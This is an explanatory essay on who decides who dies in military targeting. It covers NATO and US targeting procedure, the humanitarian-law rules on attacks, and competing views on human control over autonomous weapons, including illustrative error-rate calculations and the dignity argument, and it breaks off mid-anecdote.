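# Who Decides Who Dies in Military Targeting: Commanders, Approved Processes and Autonomous Weapons

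## How a strike is decided, and where a machine can enter

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack and how. *JP 3-60* (2018), the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, defines it as selecting targets, ranking them and matching a suitable response to each. Governments set the limits of a campaign, commanders approve targets, lawyers advise, and a pilot or drone crew releases the weapon.

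An autonomous weapon system can take over the last steps of a strike. Once a person activates it, it selects and attacks targets without further human action, so it may kill someone whom no person picked out. Officers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether the commander who approved the operation or the machine has decided who dies, and whether the difference matters morally. Knowing how much any one person decides in an ordinary strike helps in understanding this dispute.

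### An air strike from the top down

The example here is an imaginary NATO air strike on an ammunition depot at the edge of a town. A few soldiers guard the depot, and a family lives across the road. The procedure below follows *AJP-3.9*, NATO's doctrine for joint targeting.

Political decisions come first. The North Atlantic Council, where representatives of the member governments sit, decides whether to intervene and what the campaign should achieve. It approves "target sets", broad classes such as air defences or military storage sites. It also approves the rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when and how its members may use force. This guidance may be stricter than the law for policy reasons, but never looser. Nobody at this level needs to have heard of the depot. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018), which draws on military courses, exercises and conversations with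 more than fifty practitioners, describes the political guidance as often very broad and vague.

The commander of the joint force turns this guidance into military objectives, and the staff then looks for targets that would serve them. Intelligence analysts find the depot, establish which units it supplies and check that their information is still good. (Ekelhof reports one estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of all targeting.) A board under the commander or the commander's appointee confirms that the depot fits the objectives, the law and the rules of engagement. Specialists work out which munition to use, how much of it and where it should land.

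At this stage analysts prepare a collateral damage estimate, a structured forecast of the harm the strike would cause to civilians, including the family across the road. Huntley (2022), a former US Navy lawyer who advised on such strikes between 2006 and 2016, explains in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process* that the estimate combines intelligence, historical data and computer modelling, but is not designed to account for passing civilians or secondary explosions. Leaving out secondary explosions is a serious omission when the target is an ammunition depot.

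The commander now approves the target, rejects it or suspends it, for instance because there is too little intelligence. Approved targets go on a prioritised list, which in NATO doctrine is a formal order to the air, land and sea commands to engage them. Separate lists record places the force may not strike and targets it may strike only under stated restrictions.

A legal adviser should take part from the beginning. In Huntley's account the lawyer mostly asks questions, such as how recent a report is, what connects a building to the enemy, and whether a different weapon would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians. The commander alone makes the final decision, and the lawyer cannot veto it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to strengthen the law of war, says in *In good faith* (2021) that many militaries have built legal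 principles into their training and procedures, so that law shapes even strikes in which no lawyer takes a direct part. How much the advice counts also depends on the standing of those who give it. After the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the armed services' most senior lawyers, their posts stayed empty for months, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* reported that some legal observers worried the advisory role would shrink.

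A strike on a listed target still needs approval from the target engagement authority, who may be the joint force commander or a subordinate to whom the commander has delegated this power. How far down the commander can delegate it depends on the kind of target, the risk, the weapon and the expected collateral damage. For the most sensitive targets, NATO requires review and approval at strategic or national level.

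The air command then issues its orders, and a crew takes off. The crew has little say over whether the depot is worth destroying, but NATO's doctrine requires those who carry out an attack to apply the law and the rules of engagement to the facts available to them. They should cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If a school bus stops at the depot gate, the crew may be the only people in the chain who can see it in time.

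### Planned and unplanned targets

The depot is a case of deliberate targeting, in which the staff develops and approves a target in advance, sometimes over months. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that emerge during an operation, such as lorries that a surveillance drone finds loading shells in a side street. The staff asks the same questions about the lorries as about the depot, but it may have only hours or minutes to answer them, and it must use the intelligence and weapons already available. U.S. Air Force doctrine gives military lawyers a significant role in dynamic targeting in ensuring that the target engagement authority has approved the strike.

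Decisions to strike in self-defence are faster still. Huntley treats these strikes as a form of dynamic targeting with notably fewer restrictions. The legal duty to avoid excessive civilian harm still applies, but a formal collateral damage estimate is often unnecessary, and the highest-ranking person on the ground may receive authority that would otherwise belong to a general.

Huntley notes that the vast majority of targeting in the twenty years before he wrote was dynamic, so the slower, deliberate process, with its boards and lists, is a poor guide to what usually happened in recent American campaigns. He also notes that reports on civilian casualties found fatal mistakes more likely in dynamic and self-defence strikes than in deliberate ones.

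### Three legal rules

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, has three main rules for attacks. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets them out most fully. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it.

Distinction is the rule that forces may direct attacks only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and at military objectives (Articles 48, 51 and 52). An object is a military objective if, by its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An ammunition depot easily meets both conditions, while a bridge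 or a power station may meet them one week and not the next. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must presume that they are, and the treaty sets a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (Additional Protocol I, Articles 51(5)(b) and 57). The rule also binds states that have not joined the treaty. In the ICRC's study of customary law, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck find that state practice has established the rule for both interstate and civil wars.

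This rule requires a comparison of two forecasts made before the attack, one of harm and one of military advantage. The treaty gives no number or formula for the comparison. Suppose the estimate for the depot predicts two deaths in the house across the road, and the commander reasonably judges the military gain large enough that those deaths would not be excessive. The strike may then lawfully go ahead. The ICRC describes such incidental harm as regrettable, and as lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive. Commanders "sacrifice" lives in the sense that they foresee and accept that some of the family will probably die, although they do not aim at them.

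The guards, by contrast, are combatants, so they are lawful targets unless they have surrendered or are out of action through wounds or sickness. Proportionality covers only harm to civilians and civilian objects. Deciding who dies therefore includes deciding whom to attack and whose deaths to accept as a side effect.

Article 57 sets out precautions, the practical duties that support the other two rules. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and drop any plan whose expected harm is excessive. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. An attack must be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes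 apparent" that the target is protected or the harm excessive. The Article does not specify to whom this must become apparent. The answer is fairly obvious when there is a crew in the cockpit, but much less so when nobody is watching the weapon.

### Where machines enter

Software can enter this process long before anyone releases a weapon. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or attacks for a person to approve, but does not release weapons itself. Simpler aids are well established. Ekelhof describes one program that calculates the likely effect of most conventional weapons and another that estimates collateral damage. The ICRC accepts that commanders may use decision-support systems, and that good ones may help reduce civilian harm, so long as people determine whether an attack is lawful.

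An autonomous weapon system enters at the other end of the process, when force is applied to a target. States have not agreed on a definition, but the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how such weapons work. A person activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure things such as heat, shape, movement or radar signals, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a generalised "target profile", for example the outline and infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. This does not require artificial intelligence. Landmines work this way, with weight as the profile, and so do the guns that defend warships against incoming missiles when they run in automatic mode. Apart from mines, armed forces have mostly used such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator who can intervene.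 The ICRC sees these limits loosening. Newer types include loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike, and some of which can find their own targets.

Writers on the subject often sort weapons by the place of the human in the "loop" of selecting and attacking a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the American usage:

| Phrase | What the person does | The shells in the side street |
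|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Selects the target or specific group of targets; the weapon may steer itself there | An operator picks out one lorry and fires a guided missile at it |
| Human on the loop | Monitors the weapon and can halt an attack | A loitering munition searches the district for lorries of that type while an operator watches |
| Human out of the loop | Activates the weapon and takes no further part | The same munition searches with nobody able to intervene |

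The munition under supervision is an autonomous weapon in the sense used here because its operator does not choose the target. The operator can stop an attack, but if they do nothing, the strike goes ahead. A missile that guides itself to a lorry its operator chose is not autonomous in this sense, however advanced its guidance.

### Three meanings of "deciding"

People who argue about who "decides" may have three different acts in mind. The first is setting the policy, which covers what kinds of target a force may attack, under what rules, and how much civilian harm it will tolerate. The second is approving the attack, which means giving the permission a strike requires. The third is settling which particular person or object the weapon hits.

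In the depot strike, the Council and the joint force commander set the policy, and the target engagement authority approves the attack. Since a depot doesn't move, that approval almost completely determines what the bomb will hit. It leaves some uncertainty about who will die, because nobody chose which guards would be on duty that night or whether the family would be at home. Some of this uncertainty existed in war long before autonomous weapons, and anyone who condemns those weapons for it has to explain why the bomb is different.

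A loitering munition separates these acts much further. A commander may have approved the district, the hours and the target profile, and may have judged the likely civilian harm with care. But which lorry the weapon hits, and which driver and passers-by it kills, depends on what its sensors detect after launch. The ICRC objects to the claim that such a weapon makes a "decision", because a human always decides to launch it and to carry out the attack. It also warns that users do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike. Both statements can be true because approving an attack and determining its victims are separate acts, and the remaining dispute is over which of them a person must perform.

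Some people locate control in the approved process. They hold that commanders who set the limits, weigh the expected harm and order the launch have decided who dies in the sense that matters, even when a sensor determines the details. Others hold that a person must judge each attack on human beings, and that careful planning cannot replace that judgement. A third group holds that machines may make the judgement wherever they would make fewer lethal mistakes than people.

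## The case that control lies in the approved process

By the time anyone launches an autonomous weapon, people have chosen the goals of the campaign, decided what kinds of target would serve those goals, and picked the weapon for a particular area and day. Those who locate control in the approved process argue that a debate about the weapon's last few seconds leaves out most of these choices. Roorda (2015) works through the argument phase by phase in *NATO's Targeting Process*, a chapter in a book for defence policymakers.

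Roorda would rather not call such weapons "autonomous", because the word suggests a machine that governs itself and leads people to ask whether it can do a soldier's job. He asks instead how well the person who sends the weapon has judged what it will do. His hardest example is a platform launched to find and attack enemy tanks in a certain area.

### The six phases

The NATO process that the depot strike followed has six phases, which overlap and repeat in practice. They apply to the tank hunter as follows.

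1. The staff analyses the commander's goals and turns them into concrete tasks, such as destroying the armoured units behind a river.
2. The staff develops, validates, nominates and prioritises targets. Some are specific, such as one vehicle at a known location. Others belong to a set that the force has approved as a whole, such as enemy tanks of a certain type, before anyone has found the individual tanks.
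3. The staff compares the available weapons. The tank hunter goes on the list beside aircraft and artillery. It comes off again if it cannot do the job, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive, or if another weapon would better avoid such harm.
4. The commander assigns a weapon and a unit, and passes on any restrictions. These may be loose for a unit that the commander trusts to comply, and tight for one that the commander doubts.
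5. The unit plans the mission in finer detail, looking at things like when civilians are on the roads and how fragments will spread. Its commander approves the use of this weapon, and the unit carries out the attack.
6. The staff assesses the result and adjusts the goals and tasks for the next round.

As with the loitering munition over the side street, none of this settles which particular vehicles the weapon will hit.

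### The point of no return

Roorda identifies one "central decision" within the fifth phase, at the point of no return, after which no person can change the direct violent effects of an attack. For a sniper, this is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes after launch, when reprogramming stops being feasible. For the tank hunter, it comes when the platform takes off, even if it doesn't find a tank until much later.

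Whoever makes this decision must be satisfied that the expected effects will comply with the law and with the force's own orders. Roorda lists five things the person needs to know about:

- the situation at the time of the decision
- how the weapon is likely to function and what effects it will have, including how well its operator can aim it
- how the situation might change between the decision and the effect
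- how accurate the intelligence is
- what the law and the orders require

The third item may be the hardest of the five for someone launching a tank hunter, but a sniper hardly needs to think about it because the bullet arrives almost at once.

If the person is not convinced, they should postpone the attack and keep planning, or cancel it. Roorda lists many ways to reduce the uncertainty. Planners can shrink the area, shorten the mission, gather more intelligence, or restrict the weapon to targets that look nothing like the civilian objects nearby. They can also issue a warning, set up a perimeter to keep the situation from changing, or choose a different weapon. The tank hunter therefore does not have to be good enough for every circumstance. If it often confuses tanks with tractors, a commander might still use it lawfully in a desert with no tractors.

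### Whom the law addresses

Roorda rejects the argument, made by many critics, that autonomous weapons would be unlawful because a machine cannot tell soldiers from civilians or weigh civilian harm against military advantage. He says no rule requires a weapon to do either. He calls the rules "result oriented" because they require attacks to comply, whether compliance comes from the weapon's abilities or from the way people use it.

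Under the NATO doctrine that Roorda quotes, targeting decisions are judged by whether people took the precautions that were reasonably feasible at the time, not by hindsight. Recklessness, negligence and wilful blindness are not excused. The relevant effects are therefore those a person could reasonably expect at launch. If the tank hunter hits a bus, that does not by itself prove the launch was unlawful, but a commander who never asked whether it might hit one would have little defence.

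Cherry and Johnson, in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reach a similar conclusion from American doctrine. Both were officers teaching international law at the US Naval War College. They cite the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, under which legal duties fall on persons, but a weapon may make "factual determinations", such as whether to fire. They compare an autonomous system to a platoon of Marines, whose commander states the mission and its limits and leaves them to work out how to achieve it. The comparison gives the system too much credit, because Marines have legal duties of their own and can notice when the situation no longer matches their commander's description.

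Cherry and Johnson ask more of commanders than Roorda does in two respects. They hold that a commander's approval remains valid only while the attack stays proportionate, up to the moment it happens, so new information about civilians requires a reassessment. They also hold that the law forbids using an autonomous weapon if an available human-controlled weapon would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians and no undue risk to friendly forces. On this view, the comparison of weapons in the third phase can rule out an autonomous weapon.

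Ekelhof places most target selection even earlier, in the months of preparation that make up the second phase, although people usually describe it as something the weapon does. She cites research on American drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the entire engagement process, including planning and training, and not just on the aircraft.

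Ekelhof warns that decisions at one step of the targeting process limit what people can decide at later steps. Software that chooses which images an analyst sees, or that labels someone a combatant, can shape the target list before a commander looks at it. Human control can then shrink even if the force owns no autonomous weapons. Roorda admits that his argument would not cover machines that took over the whole process, from setting goals to deciding when to launch, but in 2015 he thought this very unrealistic. Ekelhof shows that machines could weaken it well before that point, because his argument relies on people having done the earlier steps themselves.

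### Limits that go with the weapon

A commander who will be out of contact with a weapon can control it only through what they decide before launch. The main limits they can set are on the class of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

The Mark 60 CAPTOR, an American mine from the Cold War, was limited to one class of target, submarines. It lay on the seabed and launched a torpedo at any submarine it detected by sound, but it did not react to surface ships. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux 2026), a study for the US Army War College, suggests similar limits for loitering munitions. They might attack only armoured or tracked vehicles, or only groups of three or more vehicles on an enemy supply route. The limit to armoured or tracked vehicles looks safer, since families fleeing a town also drive in groups.

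On area, Deveraux cites a 2018 US proposal to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The US delegation argued that using a weapon that can operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex is much like shelling the complex with artillery. On duration, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in American weapons, requires them to complete their attacks within a time and an area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. According to Deveraux, a weapon that cannot finish in time must get new instructions from a person, return to base or destroy itself.

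The fourth limit is sometimes built into the hardware. A munition that blows itself up can make only one attack, but a platform that carries several missiles needs a setting that determines when it stops attacking.

Navies have worked with such settings for decades. Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, connects a ship's radars to its missiles and can fire without separate approval for each shot. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, describes how the commander chooses in advance among sets of rules known as doctrines. These can give the system more freedom against one kind of threat than against another, and the system then acts within the chosen rules.

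Carey doubts that this would work as well for swarms of attack drones. A warship moves slowly, mostly defends itself and has a large crew for the number of weapons aboard. A drone might cross a village, a friendly platoon and an empty stretch of enemy territory in a single flight, and no single set of rules suits all three. Rules strict enough for the village would remove most of the benefit of autonomy when the drone is over empty territory. A commander also cannot change the rules mid-flight if jamming has cut the link, as it routinely does in Ukraine.

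Carey's solution, published in August 2026, ties the rules to a map. Armies already do something similar with kill boxes, blocks of ground on a grid that a commander opens and closes for attack at stated times. Carey would divide the whole battlefield into cells and give each one a risk classification, a ceiling on autonomy and an expiry time. Each weapon would carry a certified rating for how reliably it performs a given task. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitably rated weapon could attack a defined class of target on its own. In a cell with a hospital, a weapon would need a higher rating to do this, and any weapon without one would need direct human control.

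The weapon would carry the map, so the limits would hold without a radio link. It would change its behaviour when it crossed a boundary or when its clock reached a set time, and once a window expired it would switch to its most restrictive mode. Navigation drifts when a weapon has no outside signal to correct it, so Carey would not certify a weapon for autonomous attacks in a cell unless it could establish its position accurately enough.

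This would leave a clear record. After a wrongful attack, investigators could ask who had classified the cell, whether the classification was right at the time, and whether the weapon's rating was right. But Carey's plan shares a weakness with the fixed settings he criticises. If jamming stops a commander from changing a weapon's rules in flight, it also stops them from sending a new map. An expiry time limits how long an outdated map can do harm, but does not correct the map. Carey concedes that the main task is getting the designations right and keeping them right as the battle moves. He also expects software to become better than people at classifying cells, and would welcome machine-drafted maps so long as people make the final decision. Those people would then depend on software in much the way that worries Ekelhof.

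### A tank hunter in a box

A simple calculation shows what these limits can achieve. All the figures are illustrative.

Suppose a weapon searches a box of open country for tanks. Each time it meets a civilian vehicle, there is a 0.5 percent chance that it mistakes the vehicle for a tank and attacks, so there is a 99.5 percent chance that it does not. If it meets 20 such vehicles, and its errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is

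1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 9.5%

A weapon that correctly identifies 199 out of 200 cars therefore has almost a one in ten chance of attacking civilians on this mission. If the commander picks a smaller box with only 5 civilian vehicles, the chance falls to 1 − 0.995^5, or about 2.5 percent. A shorter search can also lower the chance. If 5 vehicles an hour drive through the box, cutting the search from four hours to one reduces the number exposed from 20 to 5.

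The result also depends on an error rate measured in tests. Smoke, camouflage or an unfamiliar make of lorry could raise that rate in the field.

| Civilian vehicles met | Chance of a wrongful attack at 0.5% error | At 2% error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 33.2% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 86.7% |

If the true error rate is 2 percent, the small box is as dangerous as the commander believed the large one to be.

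If tanks and cars are spread evenly over the country, a box with a quarter of the area holds a quarter of the tanks as well as a quarter of the cars. A commander who wants the remaining tanks must search the other three quarters too, and using four weapons in four small boxes brings the total risk back to 9.5 percent. So a tight limit on each mission does not by itself limit the harm of a campaign. Shrinking the box improves the ratio of tanks hit to civilians hit only if intelligence can place it where there are many tanks and few cars.

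The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. A weapon might mistake one model of harvester for a tank nearly every time. Where nobody owns that model, the formula overstates the danger, but on a farm with six of them the weapon might attack all six. A limit on the number of attacks caps the deaths from a repeated error, even when the box is badly chosen. The calculation also counts each vehicle once, but a loitering weapon may pass the same parked van many times and could make a new mistake on each pass.

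Engineers use the same reasoning. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, models munitions that search an area on their own and can each attack once. If false attacks occur at an average rate of α per square kilometre, the chance of searching an area A without one is e^(−αA). At a rate of 0.01, a munition that finds no real target has a 39 percent chance of making a false attack somewhere in 50 square kilometres, and a 9.5 percent chance in 10. (The victim could be a rock or a wreck as well as a car.)

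Jacques calculates α, the rate of false attacks, by multiplying the density of objects that might fool the munition by the chance that a given object will, so the rate depends on the place as well as the weapon. He expects far fewer false attacks from a munition searching for a missile launcher in the desert than from one searching for a command van near a highway junction. This supports Roorda's claim that nobody can judge a weapon apart from the circumstances of its use. Jacques also warns that munitions flying the same path in the same direction will tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a second munition a poor check on the first.

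Someone must also decide how closely an object has to resemble a tank before the weapon attacks. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, treats this threshold as a setting to adjust during the search to maximise the chance of attacking a real target among false ones. A stricter threshold generally spares more cars but misses more tanks, and whoever sets it makes that trade-off long before the weapon encounters either.

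Concern about search area and duration has stopped a weapon before. In the 1990s the US Air Force and Army worked on the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, which was designed to search for ground targets by itself. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense quoted by Deveraux, writes that tests succeeded but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area grew or the mission lengthened. The approved process worked here as its defenders say it should. But Deveraux adds that cheap drones and better AI have since made such weapons much more attractive.

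### When conditions change after launch

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that control at the planning stage is too permissive. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wants binding limits on autonomous weapons. They criticize what they call the "wider loop" approach, which they attribute to the Dutch government and connect with Roorda and Ekelhof. They accept that it may suit deliberate targeting, but find it largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting, which pursues targets as they emerge.

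Roorda's own description of the process supports this objection. When a force spots a previously unknown tank, a target engagement authority must normally approve the attack. With a tank hunter, a match between the sensor readings and the target profile replaces that approval, so the process is not quite the same as for other weapons. Ekelhof writes mainly about deliberate targeting and sets aside the distinct problems that autonomy raises for dynamic targeting. That leaves a large gap if, as Huntley reported, the vast majority of recent American targeting was dynamic.

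Amoroso and Tamburrini also object that a state owes civilians a duty of care throughout an attack, but none of its people can act on that duty after launch. The problem is worst for weapons that loiter. Suppose the box held five cars when the commander approved the search, and an hour later the people of a nearby village flee through it on tractors. The commander's estimate was reasonable at the time but is now badly wrong.

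Roorda can answer that the commander should have foreseen this. Possible changes in the situation are one of the five things to consider, and if a village might empty onto the road, the commander should shorten the search or cancel it. This is a good answer for foreseeable changes. For unforeseeable ones, he can point out that a bomb in mid-air also cannot react to a child who runs into the street. But a bomb falls for seconds or minutes, while a loitering weapon may search for hours, so far more can go wrong that nobody foresaw.

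Cherry and Johnson have more difficulty here, since they require commanders to respond to new information until the moment of attack, and a commander who has lost contact with the weapon cannot do so. They consider the suggestion that a person should stay in or on the loop whenever possible, but object that one could demand extra safeguards of any weapon on the same grounds. Instead they would let the weapon assess which precautions are feasible, provided the commander is reasonably certain that it can. That may be workable, but it gives up part of the original argument, Roorda's claim that the weapon does not have to make such judgements because people have already made them.

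Amoroso and Tamburrini would have a person choose each target unless an international agreement allows an exception. Such an agreement might let a person only confirm the software's selection in planned attacks on known targets. They reject weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involvement after activation, unless the limits on where and how long the weapons operate are tight enough for people to reliably trace every targeting decision to a human being.

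Two of Amoroso and Tamburrini's examples show where they draw this line. In the first, an operator sees a column of tanks and fires a salvo of missiles, which coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. The operator has chosen those tanks, and it matters little which missile hits which. In the second, the British Brimstone missile searches for targets within a kill box that its operator has marked. Brimstone cannot loiter, so the operator has reason to fire only if convinced that the box contains targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but still oppose it, because no person has selected the vehicles that the missile hits.

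They add that an early version of Brimstone, which could work only in this way, conflicted with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that would let a person pick the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this shows that even the users of such weapons have doubts about them. It also shows that rules people set in advance can keep an unsuitable weapon out of a campaign, as Roorda would expect.

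Both sides want tight limits, but for different reasons. Roorda wants them tight enough for a commander to expect lawful effects, while Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to have chosen the particular targets. Roorda might accept a search with a 2.5 percent risk of a wrongful attack, depending on the military gain. Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject it even at zero risk, because nobody picked the tanks. Better sensors and smaller search areas cannot settle this, because they disagree about whether authorising a class of killings amounts to deciding who dies.

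### Why better weapons may need tighter limits

Roorda points out a paradox in his own position. Commanders may understand a more sophisticated weapon less well and so restrict it more, even though it can cope with more complicated missions. It is easier to learn how a simple weapon will react than to predict the behaviour of one that runs on millions of lines of code.

The paradox makes sense given the five things a commander must know. A crude weapon needs tight limits because it cannot tell a tank from a tractor. An advanced one may tell them apart very well in tests but still need tight limits, because nobody is sure how it will respond to something new. Amoroso and Tamburrini agree to the extent that they treat loitering, learned behaviour and swarming as reasons for more human control, because each can make a weapon less predictable.

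One reply is to improve the commander's knowledge. Deveraux proposes special training and certification for the people who plan and operate these weapons, and a shared record of mishaps like the one the US military keeps for aviation. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that commanders need to know how a system is likely to fail and under what conditions, but do not need to write code, just as nobody expects them to know the physics of a bomb in depth. The article also accepts, however, that no testing can predict every outcome, particularly against an enemy who adapts, and that commanders rarely fully know how a system will perform or how its surroundings may change.

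Another reply is to build weapons whose behaviour people can explain, as the Pentagon's directive requires. Deveraux doubts that this will always be feasible with modern machine learning, and suggests that policy may have to allow exceptions and rely more on audits after the event. An audit may help later commanders, but it doesn't help the one who must decide on a launch without knowing how the weapon will behave. On Roorda's account, that commander should narrow the search or choose another weapon.

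### Limits under pressure

Commanders may be least willing to do this when they most need the weapon. Deveraux himself warns against sweeping restrictions that make autonomous weapons less useful, and against keeping the power to release them at too high a level. In one of his scenarios, a unit protects itself with a swarm of small drones that an operator supervises on a tablet. If the enemy is about to overrun the unit, its commander could let the operator stop supervising and join the fight while the drones carry on alone. The commander would have planned for this in advance, so it still counts as control through the approved process, but supervision would end at the most chaotic point of the battle.

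The process can also be cut short. Ekelhof reports that NATO members overestimated their targeting capacity in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State. Forces can use up their prepared targets within days or weeks and then mostly react to whatever appears. New targets then don't get the months of analysis and review on which her argument rests. She also expects that states in a major war may discard their self-imposed limits if their enemies are willing to take greater risks.

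## The case that a person must judge each attack on people

Some critics would object to an autonomous weapon even if it never hit a wrong target. They hold that a person must judge each attack on people, and that a commander cannot do this in advance by approving an area, a length of time and a target profile. One argument is that respect for the people being killed requires a person to make that judgment. Another is that the lawfulness of a killing depends on the situation at the time, so nobody can judge it beforehand. Better machines might weaken the second argument, but they would not affect the first.

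### The dignity argument

Philosophers and lawyers usually call the argument about respect the dignity argument. Two of its best-known advocates are Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who raised it with the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 as special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and Peter Asaro, an American philosopher of technology. On their view, only someone able to recognise what a killing takes away may kill a person. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

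1. Every human being has a worth that others must respect. Enemy soldiers keep this worth even when the law permits killing them.
2. Respecting it requires whoever takes a life to consider that life, and to decide whether to take it or spare it.
3. Only someone who understands what it is for a person to die can make that decision.
4. A machine does not understand this. It compares sensor readings with a target profile.
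5. When an autonomous weapon picks out a person after launch, no human being has considered that person's life either.
6. The killing therefore fails to respect the victim, even if the victim was a lawful target and the weapon worked perfectly.

This argument does not depend on error rates. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit philosophy student, also sets aside accuracy and reliability in *The machines must not choose who dies*, a post on the ICRC's blog, and asks what people owe to those whose lives are at stake. Anyone who accepts the conclusion on these grounds must stand by it even if machines would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

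Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, quote a version of this argument by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who builds on Thomas Nagel's work. Sparrow holds that even in war people must acknowledge one another as persons, and that a decision to kill must be compatible with that relationship. He argues that the relationship is missing when an autonomous weapon attacks, because nobody decides whether the target should live or die. He finds this absence of intention "profoundly disrespectful".

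The philosopher Susanne Burri disagrees. She argues that a lion is not inconsiderate when it hunts its prey, and that a robot is not disrespectful when its algorithms lead it to attack an enemy combatant. She is surely right about the robot. But when a ruler throws prisoners to a lion, people may still blame the ruler, even though nobody blames the lion. Likewise, if an autonomous weapon wrongs its victims, the people who sent it are responsible, and Burri's comparison does not establish whether they showed enough respect.

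Amoroso and Tamburrini have a different reply to Burri, who they think reduces a decision about taking a life to a check that the target is legitimate. A sniper may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier who is washing in a stream, but may also decide to let him finish and go. A weapon programmed to attack soldiers will attack him whenever its sensor readings match its target profile. The victim therefore loses something fairly concrete, the chance that someone who could lawfully kill him will choose not to.

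How much that chance of mercy is worth depends on the sniper. Advocates of the dignity argument require a killer who can recognise a human life, but a soldier who shoots out of hatred or without thinking also has that ability. They could require soldiers to use it, but then much of the killing humans do would not meet that standard. (Whether a killer must also act for the right reasons is a separate dispute.) If the ability alone is enough, the victim gains only a possibility of mercy, which is very small in some battles.

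### Artillery, cruise missiles and mines

Soldiers killed people they could not see long before autonomous weapons existed. A gun crew that shells a trench several miles away knows nothing about the individual men in it. A cruise missile may take an hour to reach an enemy headquarters, where it kills whoever is there, including any cleaners. A mine can kill someone years after a soldier buried it. If respect requires a person to consider each victim as an individual, using any of these weapons violates that requirement, as does bombing the depot.

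One reply is that a person still chose the target in the artillery and cruise missile attacks. The officer who orders the shelling does not know the men's names but has decided to kill the people in that trench, and the shell will not redirect to other people if the trench is empty. The ICRC draws a similar contrast on legal grounds, between autonomous weapons and weapons whose user applies force to a specific target at a specific time and place.

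This reply does not cover some uses of artillery. Suppose a battery shells a crossroads at intervals all night to hit whatever comes along. The officer has chosen the place and the times, but has nobody in particular in mind. Using a loitering munition that waits above the same crossroads and attacks only when soldiers appear seems at least as respectful towards the people who use the road. To be consistent, advocates of the dignity argument could condemn the shelling too, but they would then be asking armies to give up a good deal of ordinary warfare as well as autonomous weapons.

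Mines are an easier case for defenders of the dignity argument, because they can agree that mines are wrong. In 1997 a large majority of states agreed to ban mines that a person sets off. But the ICRC explains the ban by the mines' indiscriminate effects, above all on civilians. That objection would not apply to a mine that reacted only to soldiers, though such a mine would still be wrong under the dignity argument. The treaty is good evidence that states can outlaw weapons triggered by people, but weak evidence that they did so out of respect for soldiers.

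Given these comparisons, a defender of the argument must choose between two readings of the second premise. If considering a life means considering an individual, the argument rules out most long-range weapons. If it is enough to consider a specific group of people on a specific occasion, the argument allows the shelling of the trench. But it might then also allow a commander to send an autonomous weapon against the same trench, if the weapon stops searching after two minutes. On this second reading, the dignity argument is strongest against weapons that search a wide area or wait for a long time, and much weaker against autonomy in general.

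### Reading a situation at the time

The argument from context starts from what soldiers need to know before they may kill. Ramos (2026) makes it from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People*, an article for the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point. In August 2009, Ramos led a platoon of Army Rangers, an elite infantry force, in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. The platoon had been fighting for twenty hours and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it.

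Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

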